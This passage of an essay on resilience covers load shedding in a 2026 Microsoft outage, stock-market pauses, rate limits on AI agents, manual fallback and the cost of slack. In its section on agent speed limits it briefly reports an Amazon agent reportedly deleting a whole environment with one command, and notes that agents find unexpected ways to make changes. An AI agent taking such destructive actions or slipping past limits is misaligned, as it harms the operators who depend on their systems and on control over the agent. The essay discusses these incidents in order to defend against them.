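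Turning work away is cheaper than either measure. If two servers fail in the single pool of ten, the other eight can carry 800 units. An operator who accepts all 850 will soon be unable to serve anyone, but refusing 50 units, about 6 percent of the work, keeps the rest running. The operator needs to know the load and the capacity but not why the servers failed. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* recounts that Microsoft first blamed a rise in load and only later the missing servers. Refusing some requests would have helped with either problem.

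### Microsoft's repairs

Most of the repairs Microsoft has announced would also help against failures with other causes. According to Windows Central, the company plans to divide the capacity of its gateways, make its failure zones smaller, and change how it distributes traffic and what Teams does when a gateway fails. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, which draws on internal memos seen by Reuters, adds load shedding and faster recovery. Microsoft wants to resolve any future incident worldwide within an hour, compared with almost 24 hours in November. It is not yet known whether the repairs work, because the next steps run into 2027 and some have no date, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

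iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that the partitions that failed in November already divided the gateway into thousands of units. More and smaller units will help only if they are separate, and the surest way to find out is to make one fail on purpose and see whether the others are affected.

The automatic rerouting of traffic is harder to judge, because it both spread the failure and helped some services recover. When North American capacity ran out, Microsoft's systems sent the traffic to other regions, which then failed as well. A strict partition would have left North Americans without email and spared everyone else. But Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered early because they could move to the second gateway, while Exchange Online, which could not, stayed down.

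One compromise is to move only as much traffic as the receiving pool has room for. In the example of two pools of five, the working pool has 75 units of spare capacity, so it can safely take 75 of the failed pool's 425 units and should refuse the other 350. To follow this rule, though, a system has to know its true capacity, and Microsoft's did not behave as expected under load.

### Five seconds in a falling market

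Stock exchanges have long used automatic pauses. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

By their account, a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. At 2:45:28 p.m. a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile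 Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, because the next trades would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

A price limit triggered the pause, so no one had to know about the fund's program or the loop it had entered. The regulators thought the pause eased the pressure to sell and gave buyers time to return.

Others doubted parts of this account. The exchange said the fund's sales were only about 1.3 percent of the day's volume in the contract. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with manipulating the same market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The official report had not mentioned him, and how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

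The effect of the pause is uncertain as well. Such pauses happen only after a steep fall, when prices may be about to turn anyway, and nobody can know what would have happened that afternoon without the five-second pause. The pause also covered only the futures contract. Many individual shares kept falling, and investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the shares' value moments before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. This remedy also worked without agreement on the cause, and it probably helped people who had sold shares for a penny more than the pause did.

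Later pauses had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to price funds whose holdings had stopped trading. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market reached both limits on the first day. Three days later it reached them again within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme. The usual explanation is that investors who see a halt coming hurry to sell before it starts. If so, the safeguard brought on the selling it was meant to interrupt. A five-second pause that traders don't expect gives them much less reason to rush.

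### Limits on what an agent may change

Unlike a pause, which stops a process after something has visibly gone wrong, a speed limit is already in force when the trouble starts. If an AI agent can change *r* items an hour and people take *T* hours to notice a problem and stop the agent, it can damage at most *r* × *T* items. Suppose an agent manages 1,000 servers. If it can change one every second, it can damage them all in under 17 minutes. If it can change only 50 an hour and its supervisors need an hour to notice the problem and stop it, it can damage at most 50 servers, or 5 percent. The drawback is that a legitimate change to all the servers takes 20 hours.

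Such a limit has to count changes rather than commands, since a single command can delete a whole environment, as Amazon's agent reportedly did. It also has to cover all the agents together. If the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test had each been allowed one change an hour, they could have made 1,200 changes an hour. Because agents find unexpected ways to make changes, the limit belongs in the system that holds the servers, where it applies however a change is made. Telling the agents to go slowly offers much weaker protection.

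Reversibility protects against mistakes that fall within the limit. For example, a storage service can keep deleted files for 30 days, so that people have time to notice and restore files an agent shouldn't have deleted. This doesn't help with sent emails or payments to strangers, so those actions are better candidates for a person's approval.

Speed limits do little against latent defects like Microsoft's, for which *T* may be months. They also slow repairs. During the outage, Microsoft's engineers sometimes applied the repair to more than half a region at once, according to iTnews. International Business Times UK reports that in a separate incident an urgent fix took five to six days to reach the whole fleet. Jason Henderson, who heads the division responsible, wants urgent security fixes to go from detection to safe worldwide deployment within an hour. A route that fast could also carry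 a bad fix everywhere within an hour, much as Cloudflare's route did with its data file. It would be safer to reserve the fastest route for restoring an earlier software version known to work, which is how Microsoft ended the outage in November.

### A day without email

Manual fallback, where people do the work by older means, requires the fewest assumptions about what has failed. The Microsoft outage tested it in many countries at once.

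Urgent work mostly continued. England's National Health Service (NHS) turned to other computer systems and paper records. A union leader quoted in Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage* said emergency call-outs seemed unaffected. London's Metropolitan Police could not take some crime reports online but could still respond to calls. IBTimes UK reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council advised people with urgent concerns to phone instead.

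Less urgent work suffered. openDemocracy (2026) reports that almost all NHS trusts lost email and that some operations, including caesareans, did not go ahead. A judge in Manchester sent jurors home, according to Outlook India, and a sheriff's office in Colorado asked people to post bond in person because its online payments relied on email notifications. A large Indian brokerage had a backup for Outlook but found it harder to replace client calls on Teams.

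Staff also had to catch up afterwards. The union leader warned of a "massive backlog" because emergency staff couldn't refer patients in the normal way. Suppose a hospital sends 300 referrals a day by computer, can manage 120 on paper, and can process 330 a day once the computers return. A one-day outage leaves it 180 behind. It then catches up by only 30 a day, so it needs six days to recover. The backlog grows each day the outage lasts, so a fallback that seems adequate for an afternoon may not be adequate for a week.

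Some of the fallbacks were unplanned. *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* mentions a Taiwanese financial company that confirmed trades by fax. Perrow had noticed something similar when old computers misread the date at the start of 2000. Cash machines, traffic lights and some power plants failed, but the failures stayed separate, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. He wanted researchers to study the alternative paths that operators and even customers discover without help from engineers. The fax is a good example, but it worked only because both sides still had fax machines.

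Email has some slack, because a mail server that can't deliver a message keeps it and tries again. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages. Some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days did expire. The retries also added to the backlog that slowed recovery.

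### When people have to replace the AI's judgement

Paper and telephones can replace email fairly well because email mainly carries information from one person to another. But when an AI system that supplies a judgement fails, the staff have to make that judgement themselves, and they may be out of practice.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel. The study compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Still, doctors would have to work without the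 AI in an outage, and the result suggests that they should do so regularly to stay in practice.

Recent rules on fallback come mostly from finance and apply to any technology. By 31 March 2025, British banks and insurers had to be able to keep disruption to each important service within a maximum tolerable level in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have a way of leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. A bank whose payments depend on a rented AI model therefore has to plan for losing it, but the plan may be to switch to a second supplier that rents the same model.

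The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can interrupt it, for instance with a stop button. It mentions backup plans only as one way developers may make such a system robust. Being able to stop the AI only partly protects a hospital if nobody there can do the AI's work.

### The price of looser coupling

These protections take money and staff time. Replacing one pool of ten servers with two pools of six requires 20 percent more servers, and most of the extra capacity stands idle on an ordinary day. A nurse who spends a morning practising with paper forms can't see patients during that time.

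Slack also tends to disappear. An owner who sees spare servers sit idle for three years may put them to use, and nobody notices the lost protection until two servers fail on the same day. Slack can hide warnings too, because operators have less reason to investigate small failures that the system absorbs. According to International Business Times UK, the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said that the component behind the outage had been through about ten years of "acceptable failures".

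Perrow's premise that safety devices bring new ways to fail applies here too, as Microsoft's rerouting showed, but it applies less to measures that remove something. Two unconnected pools have fewer ways to interact than one large pool, and storing a smaller amount of poisonous gas makes a factory safer without an extra alarm. Pauses, load shedding and speed limits add mechanisms whose settings someone can get wrong, as China's regulator found. Where either approach would work, removing a connection is usually safer.

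General protection is also a poor substitute for dealing with a specific danger that people understand. Slack would have done little for the soldiers at Dhahran, who needed the software correction that specialists had already written for the Patriot's computer. Limits on spread do little good if the first release of a pathogen is enough to start an epidemic.

Deliberate attackers are a particular problem because they can learn the limits and stay below them. A hospital that knows of a security flaw in its records software should fix it immediately. Separate databases might confine a thief to one department, and a cap of 50 records an hour would slow the theft, but a thief copying at that rate around the clock could still take 36,000 records in a month.
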